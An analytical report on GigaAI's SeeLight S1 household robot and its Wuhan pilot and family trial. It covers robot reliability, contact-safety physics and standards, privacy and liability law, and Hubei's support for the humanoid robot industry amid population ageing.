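In the videos, a robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half and took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). When it failed to grasp the last object in the living room, it tried again from another angle. The seven-job calculation depends on this kind of recovery. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted about four hours of footage. At a minute and a half each, the 237 successes alone would take almost six hours, so the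 footage is probably a selection.

Besides reliability, Epoch AI assesses robots on speed, cost and how well they handle new places and objects. GigaAI's paper gives times only for the System 3 experiments and doesn't estimate what a completed chore would cost.

Companies have reported much higher success rates for narrower work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covers a model that its developer, the robotics company Generalist, considers ready for production on a broad range of physical skills. Sunday Robotics reported 99.1% for folding laundry in new homes, which suggests that a robot can score high on a single chore even in an unfamiliar home. A general-purpose robot such as the S1 would have to reach that level on many chores.

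### What reporters saw in China

The Chinese company X Square Robot already sends robots into customers' homes. Its partner 58.com, a household services platform, sends a human cleaner with each robot. Reports on the service include no success rate from the company, but journalists have watched the robots work.

Lim (2026) gives the most detailed account in *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*. She booked a three-hour visit to her Shenzhen flat for 149 yuan, the same price as a cleaner without a robot. The Quanta X1 Pro, a 1.6-metre wheeled robot, arrived with a cleaner and an engineer. Like the S1, it had two arms with grippers.

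The robot pushed in two dining chairs and put two pairs of shoes on a rack, though it dropped one pair and needed a second try. It folded four pieces of laundry in roughly 27 minutes. The trousers and a cardigan each slipped off the couch once and took almost nine minutes, while the two blouses each took about half as long. It also threw away a sweet wrapper and a leaflet, making a separate trip to the bin for each.

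Other jobs went less well. Lim asked the robot to wipe the table, which wasn't one of its usual tasks, and gave it a cloth and a bottle of detergent. It moved the cloth over the table but set the bottle aside and left crumbs. It then failed to pull a full bag out of the trash can, and the engineer finished the job. Meanwhile, the cleaner did the rest of the flat, including the dishes, which the robot couldn't wash because its hands weren't waterproof.

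These results fit the pattern in GigaAI's and Figure's tests. X Square's robot did reasonably well at chores it had trained for, often with a second attempt, and poorly when Lim gave it something new. A single visit to see a robot other than the S1 can't establish the S1's success rate, but the account includes failures that a company video would probably leave out.

Other reports are broadly consistent. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) gives no success rate but describes a Beijing cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, who found her work a little easier with the robot. Euronews' *China tests AI robot cleaners in homes* (2026), which features the same cleaner, says the robot still needs close human help and struggles with basic dexterity. *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026), published on a Shenzhen government website in March, is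 more favourable and describes a robot that sorted scattered shoes, tidied tabletops and cleared away toys in a resident's home.

The unnamed housekeeping robots that Shen and Du mention folded clothes about as slowly as the one in Lim's flat, but the similarity isn't enough to identify them as X Square's.

The engineer at Lim's home also had to help the robot over the raised threshold at the front door, fix a loose wire on its arm twice, and sort out its internet connection. A success rate for folding clothes doesn't include these problems, and GigaAI's paper doesn't report how often the H01 needed repairs or a restart between trials.

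## What happened to the 100 pilot units and the free family trial?

GigaAI probably moved a batch of S1s into a Wuhan housing community by early June 2026, but it is unclear how many were used in occupied homes. There is no clear public evidence that the separate family trial had begun by early December. GigaAI doesn't appear to have published results from either the pilot or the trial.

### The timetable

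eWeek reported that 100 units would go into employee housing linked to high-tech industrial zones in May 2026, and that free household trials in Wuhan would follow in the first half of 2027. humanoid.guide's *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, a summary of a Fast Company article, gives the same dates.

By 7 June the family trial had apparently moved forward. Wu visited Optics Valley on 5 June and wrote for China News Service that GigaAI planned to offer 100 free trial places in the third quarter of 2026. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that trials would open to real households in the same quarter.

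| Date | Source | Pilot units | Family trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | eWeek | 100 planned for employee housing that month | First half of 2027 |
| Undated | humanoid.guide | 100 planned for employees' homes at the end of the month | First half of 2027 |
| 7 June | 武 | First 100 already in a residential community | 100 places, third quarter of 2026 |
| 7 June | Shen and Du | First 100 "have entered household testing" | Third quarter of 2026 |
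| 8 June | China Daily | Not mentioned | 100 robots, from the third quarter of 2026 |
| 8 June | Lim | Not mentioned | "Next year" |
| 15 June | Stuff | 100 robots still to enter homes | Not mentioned |
| 25 August | 中华网 | S1 at work in a named Wuhan community, no number given | Not mentioned |

China Daily and Lim published conflicting dates on the same day. Lim was describing what GigaAI had announced in May, so her "next year" probably reflects the older timetable. Zhu's statement to Shen and Du is better evidence of what the company intended in June. None of these articles mentions a change of plan.

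Both dates could also be right. 武 writes that GigaAI would open applications in the third quarter. If the company planned to spend the autumn choosing families, the robots might not have reached them until 2027. China Daily reports that the whole project would start in the third quarter, which fits less well, although the project could start with recruitment.

If GigaAI promised to have robots in family homes by the end of September, it is either more than two months late or has placed them with very little publicity. If the May timetable still holds, it has until the end of June 2027 to do so.

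### One hundred robots or two hundred?

The two plans are easy to confuse because both involve the number 100. China Daily describes 100 robots that have not yet been sent out, while Shen and Du describe 100 that have already arrived. The two articles therefore seem to contradict each other.

The 100 pilot units and the free family trial almost certainly involve different groups of homes. In one article, 武 describes the first 100 robots as already in the community and 100 trial places as still to come. The May reports also separate the two, and geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* describes a "two-phase experiment" that starts with employees and other households connected to the technology industry.

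It is less certain that GigaAI planned to use 200 robots. 武 refers to 100 places in the family trial, not 100 new machines, and the company could have moved the pilot units from employees to families after the pilot ended. It could also have given families the S2, which it was promising for the same quarter.

### Did 100 robots really enter homes?

There is little evidence that the first 100 units had arrived. Three articles report it, but they are not independent. eWeek drew on Shen and Du for its June article, and Shen and Du credit the claim to China News Service. 武, who wrote the China News Service article, doesn't say where the figure came from, but the most likely source is GigaAI.

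武 saw a robot in the model apartment. eWeek wrote in its headline that 100 robots were going into homes, but in the article it described them as working in "model homes". Nobody lives in a model home, so a robot there doesn't encounter a toddler in the kitchen or a school bag left in the hall.

The statement that the robots had "moved into a community" and begun large-scale testing is also less specific than the headlines. It could mean that 100 occupied flats each had a robot, that a few of the flats were occupied and many were empty, or that a few robots were working and the rest were in storage.

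武 visited 16 days after the launch, so GigaAI would have had to set up more than six homes a day if it started at the launch. By comparison, the two robots in the model apartment had trained there for nearly a month. GigaAI could have moved faster if the flats had the same floor plan and appliances, as purpose-built rental housing often does. The robots could then have reused much of what they learned in the model apartment, but the pilot would have been a weaker test of how well they work in other people's homes.

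In August, 中华网 named the location as Guanggu Zhiyu (roughly "Optics Valley Residences") and said the S1 had started work there in real home settings. This fits the employee housing announced in May and makes it more likely that some version of the pilot went ahead. But the article is an advertisement, and it calls SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate "at scale" in homes without giving the number of homes.

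### The silence after August

Later coverage of home robots gives no new information about the pilot. In November, 人民日报海外版 published a long article on when home robots would reach families. It discusses several Chinese makers and Figure's 30-home trial, but not the S1. The omission is weak evidence of trouble, because the reporter was mainly covering an exhibition in Wuzhen and GigaAI may not have had a stand there.

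Other companies have given figures for how many homes use their robots, which GigaAI has not. X Square Robot told Lim in June that its robots had worked in nearly 200 homes. In July, a co-founder of the Shanghai company 未来不远 (Weilai Buyuan) said that more than 500 households were paying to use its robots (胡, 2026, *WAIC观察｜机器人进家*). Both figures come from the companies themselves and don't show how well the robots worked.

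There are several innocent explanations. humanoid.guide describes the pilot as internal testing in employees' homes. If the participants work for GigaAI, they may have been told not to discuss it. The company may have postponed the family trial until the S2 is ready, since its smaller base would suit more flats. GigaAI is also reportedly preparing to list its shares, and companies are often careful about what they disclose before a listing. It is also possible that the robots performed badly, and no public information shows which explanation is correct.

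GigaAI may also have found an easier place than the home to train its robots. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder of the robotics company 墨奇智能, told the Wuzhen conference that robots should build up their abilities in hotels and serviced apartments, which offer varied work and a steady flow of data, before moving into homes. GigaAI now plans to try out robots in furniture malls, where showrooms have sofas and kitchens but no residents' personal belongings, such as medicine. 中华网 similarly says these malls offer advantages in both the variety and the security of data.

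### Who asked to take part

By 8 June, GigaAI's WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted a robot, China Daily reports. That is over 20 for every place in the family trial, though sending a message didn't commit anyone to taking part. The company hadn't yet published the full terms, so people were applying without knowing how long the robot would stay or what it would record.

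China Daily describes three of the messages. One woman worked, looked after two children and elderly parents every day, and wanted more time with the children. A couple, both 75 and living without help, struggled with cooking and cleaning. The third writer's two dogs and two cats kept her home in a mess, and she wondered whether a robot would make life easier.

These households match the groups that GigaAI said it would favour: those with elderly people, children or pets. Zhu also told China Daily that the company would choose participants by "reflecting real-life households and covering diverse family structures". These aims conflict somewhat, because a sample weighted towards the favoured groups wouldn't represent Wuhan as a whole. People who follow a robot company on WeChat are also probably keener on robots than their neighbours. This may not matter much for an early trial, since GigaAI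 needs difficult homes more than average ones.

But those homes are also the most dangerous. An engineer who lives alone can step back from a malfunctioning robot and press a stop button, but a two-year-old can't, and a frail 75-year-old may not be quick enough. Starting with employees would therefore have been sensible, as long as GigaAI learned enough from them before moving on to families.

Some applicants also wanted the S1 to do things that no one has shown it doing. The elderly couple hoped it would chat with them and remind them to take their medication. A missed or repeated reminder could do real harm. 武 lists seven tasks that the S1 could do on its own in June, including heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and wiping tables. Shang Dengke, the project manager, said his team was teaching it to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and sort toys, with reading picture books and clearing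 up after pets to come later.

Participants would have to tell the robot to "relearn the environment" whenever furniture moves, according to 武, who says it then updates its map within minutes without a visit from an engineer. Ye Yun described a more advanced ability to China Daily, in which the robot notices the change and adapts by itself. Participants could test which account is right by moving furniture without giving the command.

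GigaAI promised participants guidance and a way to give feedback. It hasn't said whether an engineer would be present, as one was in Lim's flat, or would come if the robot broke down. Huang Quanzhou, who runs operations at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told China Daily that one purpose of the trial was to work out a commercial model for maintenance and after-sales service.

### What happens when the robot touches someone

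GigaAI's main published safeguard is a "compliant control mechanism". eWeek and humanoid.guide both report, second-hand, that the S1 stops on contact with a child or pet, which suggests that it doesn't stop beforehand.

Compliant control means the arm gives way a little when something pushes against it. The software calculates how much force each joint should need for the planned movement and compares that with the force it measures. A large enough difference means the arm has probably hit something.

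The force threshold is difficult to set. A full two-kilogram pan pulls down on the arm with about 20 newtons, and a robot that hasn't allowed for the pan's weight could mistake it for a collision. Opening a fridge or scrubbing a table also involves pushing against things. If GigaAI sets the threshold too low, the robot will keep freezing during ordinary chores, but if it's too high, the robot may not detect a kitten, which might push back with only a few newtons.

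Even a robot that detects the contact can't stop instantly. It travels a distance d that depends on its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a:

d = vt + v²/2a

If the arm were moving at half a metre per second, took a twentieth of a second to react and then slowed by 5 metres per second every second, it would travel another 5 centimetres after touching a child. At half the speed, it would travel just under 2. Five centimetres would shove a child who was free to move, but could trap a hand that was against a cupboard door. The S1's real figures are unknown, but slowing down near people would greatly shorten any robot's stopping distance.

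Freezing can also be the wrong response, because a robot that has trapped someone keeps squeezing if it just holds its position. If the gripper has closed on a finger, it should open, and if the arm has pinned someone against a wall, it should back away.

The cooking scenes in GigaAI's video raise harder problems:

- A knife can cut before the arm feels much resistance, because a sharp edge needs very little force. The robot would have to keep its distance from people while holding one.
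- Hot liquid keeps moving when the pan stops. If the robot brakes at two metres per second squared, the surface of the liquid tilts by about 11 degrees. In a pan 24 centimetres wide, the liquid rises by about 2.4 centimetres at the front edge, and more once it starts to slosh. A pan filled to within two centimetres of the rim would spill, possibly over the child the robot had stopped for.
- A dropped plate or jar doesn't touch the arm on its way down, so a contact sensor is no help to a baby on the floor underneath.
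- A hob stays on when the robot freezes in front of it. If the cat brushes against the base while the eggs are frying, someone or something has to turn off the heat.

The live demonstration avoided nearly all of this by using cooked chicken and a microwave. A cautious trial could likewise ban knives, hobs and hot liquids at first. GigaAI may well have such rules, but it hasn't published any.

胡 quotes an unnamed person in the industry as saying that a robot's mistake in a factory ruins some parts at worst, while an accident at home can injure someone.

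### Which safety standards apply

The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. The S1 fits well in the standard's "mobile servant robot" category, which is for robots that move around and handle objects for people. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

Under ISO 13482, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong and reduces each risk, first through the design itself, then through protective functions such as speed limits and emergency stops, and finally through warnings to the user. For the S1, safer design might mean rounded edges and motors too weak to crush a hand. Besides collisions, the standard covers hazards such as tipping over, hot surfaces, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot's software. A freeze on contact would address only some of these.

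The 2014 edition doesn't establish how hard a robot may safely touch a child. ISO's 2016 guidance for factory robots that work beside people gives force limits, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. But those limits are for adult workers and aren't suitable for toddlers.

China adopted ISO 13482 as a national standard, GB/T 36530, in 2018. The "T" means it is recommended, so companies don't have to follow it. In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry issued a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The system is a plan for standards covering everything from components to applications. Companies can use it to see which rules to expect, but robots can't be tested against it.

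None of the published descriptions of the S1 mentions a certificate or a test against any of these standards, though GigaAI could have tested the robot without announcing it. A family deciding whether to let the robot near a crawling baby would learn far more from an independent laboratory's report than from the phrase "compliant control mechanism".

### What the robot records

Ye Yun told China Daily that GigaAI collects data with users' consent and would use it only for "product research and optimization", which includes checking the robot's functions and finding faults. 中华网 wrote in August that GigaAI strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information.

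These promises leave a lot open. GigaAI licenses its models to other companies, and training a model it later licenses could count as product research, so a recording of one family's kitchen might help improve another company's factory robot. Ye doesn't say how long GigaAI keeps recordings, whether it blurs faces, or whether staff can watch live through the cameras.

Liu Shaoshan, who heads the embodied AI centre at a Shenzhen research institute, argues in the People's Daily Overseas Edition that home robots should process images and make decisions on the robot itself as far as possible, collect only the data a task requires, and protect that data with encryption, access controls and audits. Other makers say they already do some of this. Hu reports that some companies process and store sensitive information, such as the home's layout and the family's habits, on the device instead of uploading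 it. Tian Hua, whose company makes the T1, said it asks for the user's consent before turning a camera on or off.

GigaAI would find it hard to fully follow the advice about local processing, because it wants recordings from homes to retrain its models. It could compromise by uploading only short clips of failed tasks that the family has seen and approved. This would protect privacy better than continuous recording and still give engineers the examples they need most.

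China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is stricter than Ye's brief description of consent might suggest. When a company relies on consent, the person must give it voluntarily and with full knowledge, and can withdraw it later. Companies may collect only the minimum they need for a stated purpose. For sensitive information, which includes health data and anything about children under 14, they must have separate consent, a specific purpose and a real need for the information. They must also assess the risks beforehand, but don't have to publish the assessment.

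This affects the families GigaAI wants. In a home with a seven-year-old, almost every recording of the living room may contain sensitive information, and a parent has to consent for the child. The couple who asked for medication reminders would be giving the company details about their health.

The person who signs the form also can't consent for the other adults in the flat, whether a spouse, a visiting grandmother, a cleaner or a dinner guest. The law exempts people who handle personal information for their own household affairs, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that collects recordings to train a product. GigaAI could reduce the problem by making the robot show clearly when it is recording and letting anyone in the room tell it to stop. The published accounts don't mention either feature.

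If GigaAI's own staff or tenants of subsidized company housing took part in the pilot, some may have felt unable to refuse, and their consent would then not have been fully voluntary. The reports differ on who took part. humanoid.guide refers simply to employees' homes, while eWeek's "employee housing linked to high-tech industrial zones" could include people who work for any company in Optics Valley.

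GigaAI can delete a participant's videos if they withdraw consent and leave the trial. Removing what a neural network has already learned from those videos is much harder, and usually requires retraining the network without them.

### Who is liable for an accident

Under China's Civil Code, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, and an injured participant wouldn't have to prove that the producer was careless. A contract term that excludes liability for injuring the other party is void, so GigaAI couldn't escape responsibility just by having families sign a waiver. If personal information is misused, the company has to prove that it wasn't at fault.

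A free trial complicates this because China's Product Quality Law has long exempted a producer that hasn't yet "put the product into circulation". GigaAI could argue that a prototype on loan isn't in circulation, and the family could reply that the company chose to put it in their home. The law also exempts defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. GigaAI might try that defence, since its robot runs on a neural network and it is often hard to explain why such a network made a particular movement. But the defence would be weak if the robot had made the same mistake in the pilot.

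Proving a defect could be difficult too. If the S1 dropped a bowl of soup on a child, the cause might be a worn gripper, a bad software update, a remote operator's error or the child pulling on the arm. The best evidence would be the robot's recordings, which GigaAI would probably hold. A court might reduce the compensation if a parent had told the robot to carry soup past a toddler.

The family would also need to know which company to sue, since China Daily names the Wuhan company, not the one in Beijing, as running the trial. Both humanoid.guide and geekspin say GigaAI was founded in 2025, but the Beijing company was founded two years earlier. The 2025 date may be a mistake, or it may be when the Wuhan company was set up. A young subsidiary could have too little money to pay for a serious injury, so insurance would matter, and GigaAI hasn't said whether it has any for the trial.

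Liu told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that society still has to develop a safety, ethical and liability framework for home robots and decide which jobs are suitable for them. Until then, participants would rely mostly on the trial agreement for practical protection, and GigaAI doesn't appear to have made that agreement public.

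## Why does Hubei back a household robot?

Hubei backs the S1 mainly because it wants a robot industry. The province's ageing population makes household robots attractive, but most of the published support goes to companies that build robots rather than to people who need care. GigaAI gets some of that support directly, and much more is available to any humanoid robot company in the province.

### What GigaAI received

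The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre has given GigaAI the most help. 人民日报海外版 reports that the provincial Party committee and government planned the centre to enter the industry early, and a company began running it commercially in September 2025. Its training ground of about 3,100 square metres has dozens of mock shops, workplaces and homes, where trainers steer robots through tasks and record the movements.

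Ye Yun told the newspaper that the centre opened these facilities to GigaAI, helped it debug its robots and coordinated suppliers. He said the company had run more than 100,000 tests in the mock homes, but didn't say how many succeeded. If the tests began with the data partnership of October 2025, GigaAI averaged about 400 a day, which is plausible for a group of robots if a single attempt to grasp a cup counts as a test.

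The centre's recordings could be even more useful than its rooms. Wen, Ma and Zhang report in Hubei Daily's *湖北具身智能产业加速奔跑* (2026) that the centre records nearly 25,000 hours of real-robot data a year, about a twentieth of the national total. GigaBrain-0.7's entire training set included only about 20,500 hours from real robots. But GigaAI hasn't said how much of the centre's data it uses, and many of the recordings come from robots with different bodies. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that 40 trainers produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, which at nearly 25,000 hours a year works out at only about 12 seconds each.

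The centre was probably also a customer. GigaAI sent it the first Maker H01, and Gasgoo describes that delivery as part of a first wave of orders but gives no price. In April, Hubei Daily (2026) published a provincial planning document under which the government buys more of companies' own inventions and gives priority to the first units of new equipment. Buying the H01 would fit that policy, but the robot arrived three months before the document was published, and no published account links the delivery to the policy.

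The Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance has a less visible role. Both it and the centre regularly work with other companies. In September 2025 they agreed with a Wuhan sensor company to build a centre for training robots' sense of touch, according to China Daily's *OVC launches first humanoid robot tactile training center* (2025). Their names on the S1's launch therefore show official approval but no preference for GigaAI.

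### Who owns the centre

The published accounts don't list the centre's shareholders or how much public money it receives. In March 2025, the government zone that runs Optics Valley signed an agreement to establish it with HEC Group, a materials and medicines company, and AgiBot, a humanoid robot maker. China Daily's *OVC to establish humanoid robot innovation center* (2025) calls it a public platform open to the industry. The centre most likely has both public and private backing, but the article doesn't give anyone's share.

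The centre also earns money by selling data. In January 2026 it sold AgiBot thousands of hours of recordings, in what 人民日报海外版 calls the first such deal between Chinese companies. AgiBot had signed the agreement to set up the centre, so the sale is weak evidence that outsiders will pay for the data.

The same agreement covered the robot manufacturer Guanggu Dongzhi, which expects to be able to build more than 1,000 robots in 2027. GigaAI may therefore be testing its robots in a facility whose founders have an interest in a competitor. This isn't necessarily a problem, but it's a good reason to make the centre's ownership and data-sharing rules public.

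### Money for the whole industry

Hubei has announced a 10 billion yuan fund for humanoid robots and AI. Global Trade Alert's *China (Hubei Province): Launch of CNY 10 billion humanoid robot industry fund* classes it as a subsidy in the form of investment, open to all firms. TechNode's *China's Hubei province establishes $690 million fund to boost humanoid robot industry* (2025) describes a fund backed by investment bodies in Hubei and Wuhan, with registered capital of 5 billion yuan. It is unclear whether this is part of the 10 billion yuan fund.

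Wuhan has promised 1 billion yuan of its own. The city will accept the total loss of a seed or angel investment in a single project, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wuhan Sets Up USD139 Million Humanoid Robot Fund*. Officials who manage public money can be reluctant to back young companies because a failure may count against them, so this rule could matter as much as the size of the fund.

| Form of support | Documented for GigaAI | Available to the industry |
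|---|---|---|
| Innovation centre | Launch partner, test space, joint data factory | Training grounds, data, technical help |
| Purchases | Probably one Maker H01 | Priority for new products |
| Investment funds | No published investment | 10 billion yuan provincial fund, 1 billion yuan city fund |
| Research money | No published grant | Up to 60 million yuan for a joint laboratory |
| Premises | Model apartment and pilot housing, provider not named | 12,000-square-metre incubator with 26 companies |
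| Prizes | None published | Up to 500,000 yuan per task |

China Daily's *Wuhan unveils three-year plan for humanoid robot industry* (2025) reports the laboratory money. The prizes are for practical tasks that the centre set for teams worldwide in October 2026, including making hot dry noodles and a stuffed bean-flour pancake, both Wuhan breakfast dishes. These would be much harder to make than the breakfast of bread and reheated chicken that the S1 prepared live.

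### The argument from ageing

Huang Quanzhou of the innovation centre told China Daily that a rapidly ageing society and a growing number of dual-income households create strong demand for companionship and housekeeping. His centre helped launch the S1, so he has an interest in saying this, but official statistics strongly support his point about ageing.

| | China | Hubei |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 60 and over | 323 million, 23.0% (end of 2025) | 11.8 million, 20.4% (2020 census) |
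| Same share at the 2020 census | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| Births | 7.92 million (2025) | About 6.1 per 1,000 people, against 6.8 nationally (2022) |
| Average household | 2.62 people (2020), down from 3.10 in 2010 | About 2.65 people (2020) |

Hubei's population was older than China's as a whole in 2020, partly because many younger people had left to work in coastal provinces. Smaller households have fewer relatives at home to cook for a grandparent or notice that she hasn't got out of bed.

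Paid care is also scarce. Chinese media often cite a shortage of about 5.5 million elderly-care workers, with only about half a million in the job. A national survey found roughly 35 million older people with disabilities, so even filling that shortage would provide only about one worker for every six of them. Estimates of the shortage depend heavily on how many workers each person is assumed to need.

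The claim about dual-income households is weaker. Two-earner couples have been normal in Chinese cities for decades, and the share of women in the labour force has fallen from over 70% in 1990 to around 60%, partly because more young women are studying and more women are elderly. Huang would have a better case citing housework, since women spent just over two hours a day on it and men 45 minutes in an official 2018 time-use survey.

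### What the S1 could do for an elderly person

Older people usually need help with household tasks, such as cooking and laundry, before they need help with basic personal tasks, such as bathing, dressing and getting out of bed. A robot that reliably heated meals and put away clothes might therefore let people like the 75-year-olds who wrote to GigaAI live independently for longer.

| Need | What GigaAI has shown |
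|---|---|
| A hot meal | Reheated food live, fresh cooking only in a company video |
| Laundry and dishes | Emptied a dryer, folded clothes and loaded a dishwasher |
| Reaching a high shelf | A target for the next version |
| Medication reminders and conversation | Not shown |
| Lifting someone out of bed | Not shown, carrying capacity unpublished |
| Bathing and using the toilet | Not shown |
| Recognizing an illness or changing a dose | Not shown |

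Reaching a high shelf sounds minor, but a robot that could do it would spare an 80-year-old from climbing on a stool.

Lifting a person is much harder for a robot than lifting household objects. Holding a 60-kilogram person half a metre in front of the shoulders takes about 60 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 294 newton-metres of torque, shared between the two arms, while holding a one-kilogram pan at the same distance takes about 5. The robot would also have to support the person's head and legs, avoid bruising fragile skin and stay upright if the person grabbed its arm. Machines built to lift people have wide bases and use slings instead of grippers.

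Bathing adds water, slippery skin and a loss of privacy, because the robot would need its cameras on. Medical judgement is even harder to hand over. A robot might detect that someone hadn't eaten breakfast, but a nurse or doctor would have to decide whether the cause was a poor appetite, a drug's side effect or a stroke.

The S1 could still ease the shortage of care workers indirectly. Suppose a worker spends two hours with each client, including 30 minutes on meals and laundry. If a robot did those jobs, the worker could see four clients in six hours instead of three, ignoring travel time. The saving would disappear if the worker spent that half hour picking up dropped clothes or restarting the robot.

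Cost is a bigger obstacle for many older people. Zhu Zheng plans to halve the hardware cost by June 2027, which would bring it below $14,700, tech360.tv reports. That is about 100,000 yuan, the top of the 50,000 to 100,000 yuan range that respondents found acceptable in GigaAI's own survey. A typical retired company employee receives a pension of around 3,000 yuan a month, so the robot would take nearly three years of pension. Rural residents receive a basic pension that averages roughly 250 yuan a month, so it would take more than 30 years of theirs.

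Rural China is also older than urban China, with people aged 60 and over making up 23.8% of the rural population and 15.8% of the urban population at the 2020 census. Village houses often have raised thresholds and uneven floors, which are difficult for a wheeled robot. The first S1s would suit a well-off couple in a modern Wuhan flat far better than people living where ageing is most severe.

### Competition between provinces

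Wen, Ma and Zhang describe the industry as a contest between regions in which Beijing provides the "brain", the Yangtze Delta the "bones", Hangzhou the body and Shenzhen the speed. They then ask what Hubei should do. They mention the S1 only once, in a list of the centre's achievements. The rest of the article is mostly about factories, tunnels, sensors and parts suppliers.

National policy encouraged this contest. The government's 2023 guidelines, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, called for two or three industrial clusters by 2025, and far more than three places wanted to become one. TechNode names eight other cities with humanoid robot funds, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu.

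| Place | Published target or figure |
|---|---|
| Beijing | At least 50 core companies and more than 10,000 robots by 2027 |
| Shanghai | 100 leading companies and core output above 50 billion yuan by 2027 |
| Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou | More than 300 million yuan of support a year |
| Hubei | An industry worth more than 40 billion yuan and over 140 companies in 2026 |

The first three rows come from Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) and Tianhe District Government's *New policies fuel embodied intelligence robot industry with 300+ million yuan* (2026). Hubei's 40 billion yuan looks close to Shanghai's target, but the two may measure different things. One of the Hubei companies that Wen, Ma and Zhang describe makes electronic skin for cars and household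 appliances as well as robots. Hubei's total would be much less impressive if it included all of that company's sales.

Hubei also wants the parts to come from local companies. Wuhan's guide for research grants, *2025年度武汉市人形机器人领域重点研发计划项目申报指南*, states that projects to develop components should in principle supply at least one local robot maker. The industry alliance said in June 2026 that the province was aiming for 85% of core components to be local. Optics Valley had already reported 85% coverage of 31 key components a year earlier, but "coverage" may only mean that someone in Hubei makes each type of part, even if local robots use parts from elsewhere.

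Jobs are another motive. In July 2026 the innovation centre opened a training base with 11 universities and colleges and more than 20 companies. Zhou's *湖北成立具身智能人才培养基地* (Yicai, 2026) describes two- to three-month courses that teach vocational students to install and maintain robots, after which the students get help finding work.

Hubei is also trying to shape the industry's rules. *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reports that some of the province's robots are due to receive 29-character identity numbers. The numbers identify the maker, model and individual machine, which could help a family prove which company built a robot that injured someone. It is unclear whether the S1 will have one.

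A household robot is nevertheless an odd choice for the province. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI's "City War"* (2026) places Hubei among the inland provinces that rely on local industry rather than competing directly with the coast on consumer uses. Li Zhengxiang, the innovation centre's chairman, recommends putting Hubei's robots to work in local factories first and collecting specialized data there.

The most likely explanation is that Hubei wanted GigaAI in the province and so backed the household robot the company wanted to build. By helping with the S1, the province gained a young robot company, more training data and a product that attracts national attention, without having to make homes its main market.

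Population ageing and industrial competition both motivate Hubei's support, but competition explains the spending better. The provincial planning document lists elderly care among the uses to be demonstrated, after manufacturing and before medicine, and calls for household services to expand into care for children and older people. But Hubei's published support pays for laboratories, parts and companies, and one stated purpose of its investment fund is to help humanoid robot companies list on the stock market. A programme designed mainly around ageing would probably subsidize care homes or families, and measure how many hours of work the robots saved.

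### National plans and warnings

Beijing's interest in robots is also mainly industrial. Gasgoo reports that "embodied AI" first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2025. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*, the five-year plan that began in 2026 puts robotics at the heart of the industrial system.

Elderly care has its own, smaller national programme. In June 2025 the industry and civil affairs ministries invited companies to test elderly-care robots in real settings through 2027. Companies had to test any robot intended for homes in at least 200 households for at least six months. GigaAI's family trial is half that size and has no published length. No published account mentions GigaAI joining the programme.

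An application template for a 2026 national scheme to train humanoids in real workplaces lists manufacturing, warehouses, restaurants, medical and elderly care, and disaster relief among the scheme's priorities. The scheme does not single out ordinary homes. The sample entry in a planning template for provinces and state companies is a robot that plugs high-voltage test cables into battery packs, with a success rate of at least 99% and a target of 10 robots. That task resembles the precise, repetitive assembly work on which GigaAI's software got its highest test scores.

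The central government has also warned against too much investment. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop the same few industries, naming AI, computing power and electric cars. That November a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China had more than 150 humanoid robot makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that very similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research.

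These warnings don't seem to have reduced the number of makers much. Wen, Ma and Zhang still counted more than 140 nationwide in November 2026, although they may have used a different definition. Hubei alone had more than 10, with over 20 models between them. The S1 is aimed at different customers from most of these models, but GigaAI also plans to sell similar-looking robots to factories, a more crowded market.

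### When ordinary homes might buy one

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan Fang, engineer at a Wuhan robot maker | August 2024 | Elderly care and housekeeping in 5 to 10 years |
| Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager | June 2026 | Ordinary families in 3 to 5 years |
| Huang Quanzhou, innovation centre | June 2026 | Expensive housing and care institutions in 1 to 3 years, ordinary homes over five years and beyond |
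| Wang Feili, UBS Securities | September 2026 | Factories over 3 to 5 years, homes more distant |

In a 2024 Hubei Daily report on future industries, Yuan forecast 2029 to 2034. Shang's forecast is 2029 to 2031, and he is the most optimistic about ordinary homes, though he admitted to 武 that the robot is still too expensive for them.

Huang and Wang agree more than their tones suggest. Wang told China Daily that the home is the most promising market, though humanoids haven't yet reached a commercial turning point. If factories take until 2029 to 2031, homes would follow at about the time Huang expects ordinary families to start buying. They differ more clearly on the next three years, when Huang expects robots to become more common in care institutions and Wang expects most of the growth in factories.

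Care institutions are a sensible first step because they have wide corridors, repeated room layouts and staff who can intervene, and one robot could fold laundry for dozens of residents. But much of the work there is lifting and washing, which the S1 hasn't been shown doing, so a care home might benefit less than Huang's forecast implies.

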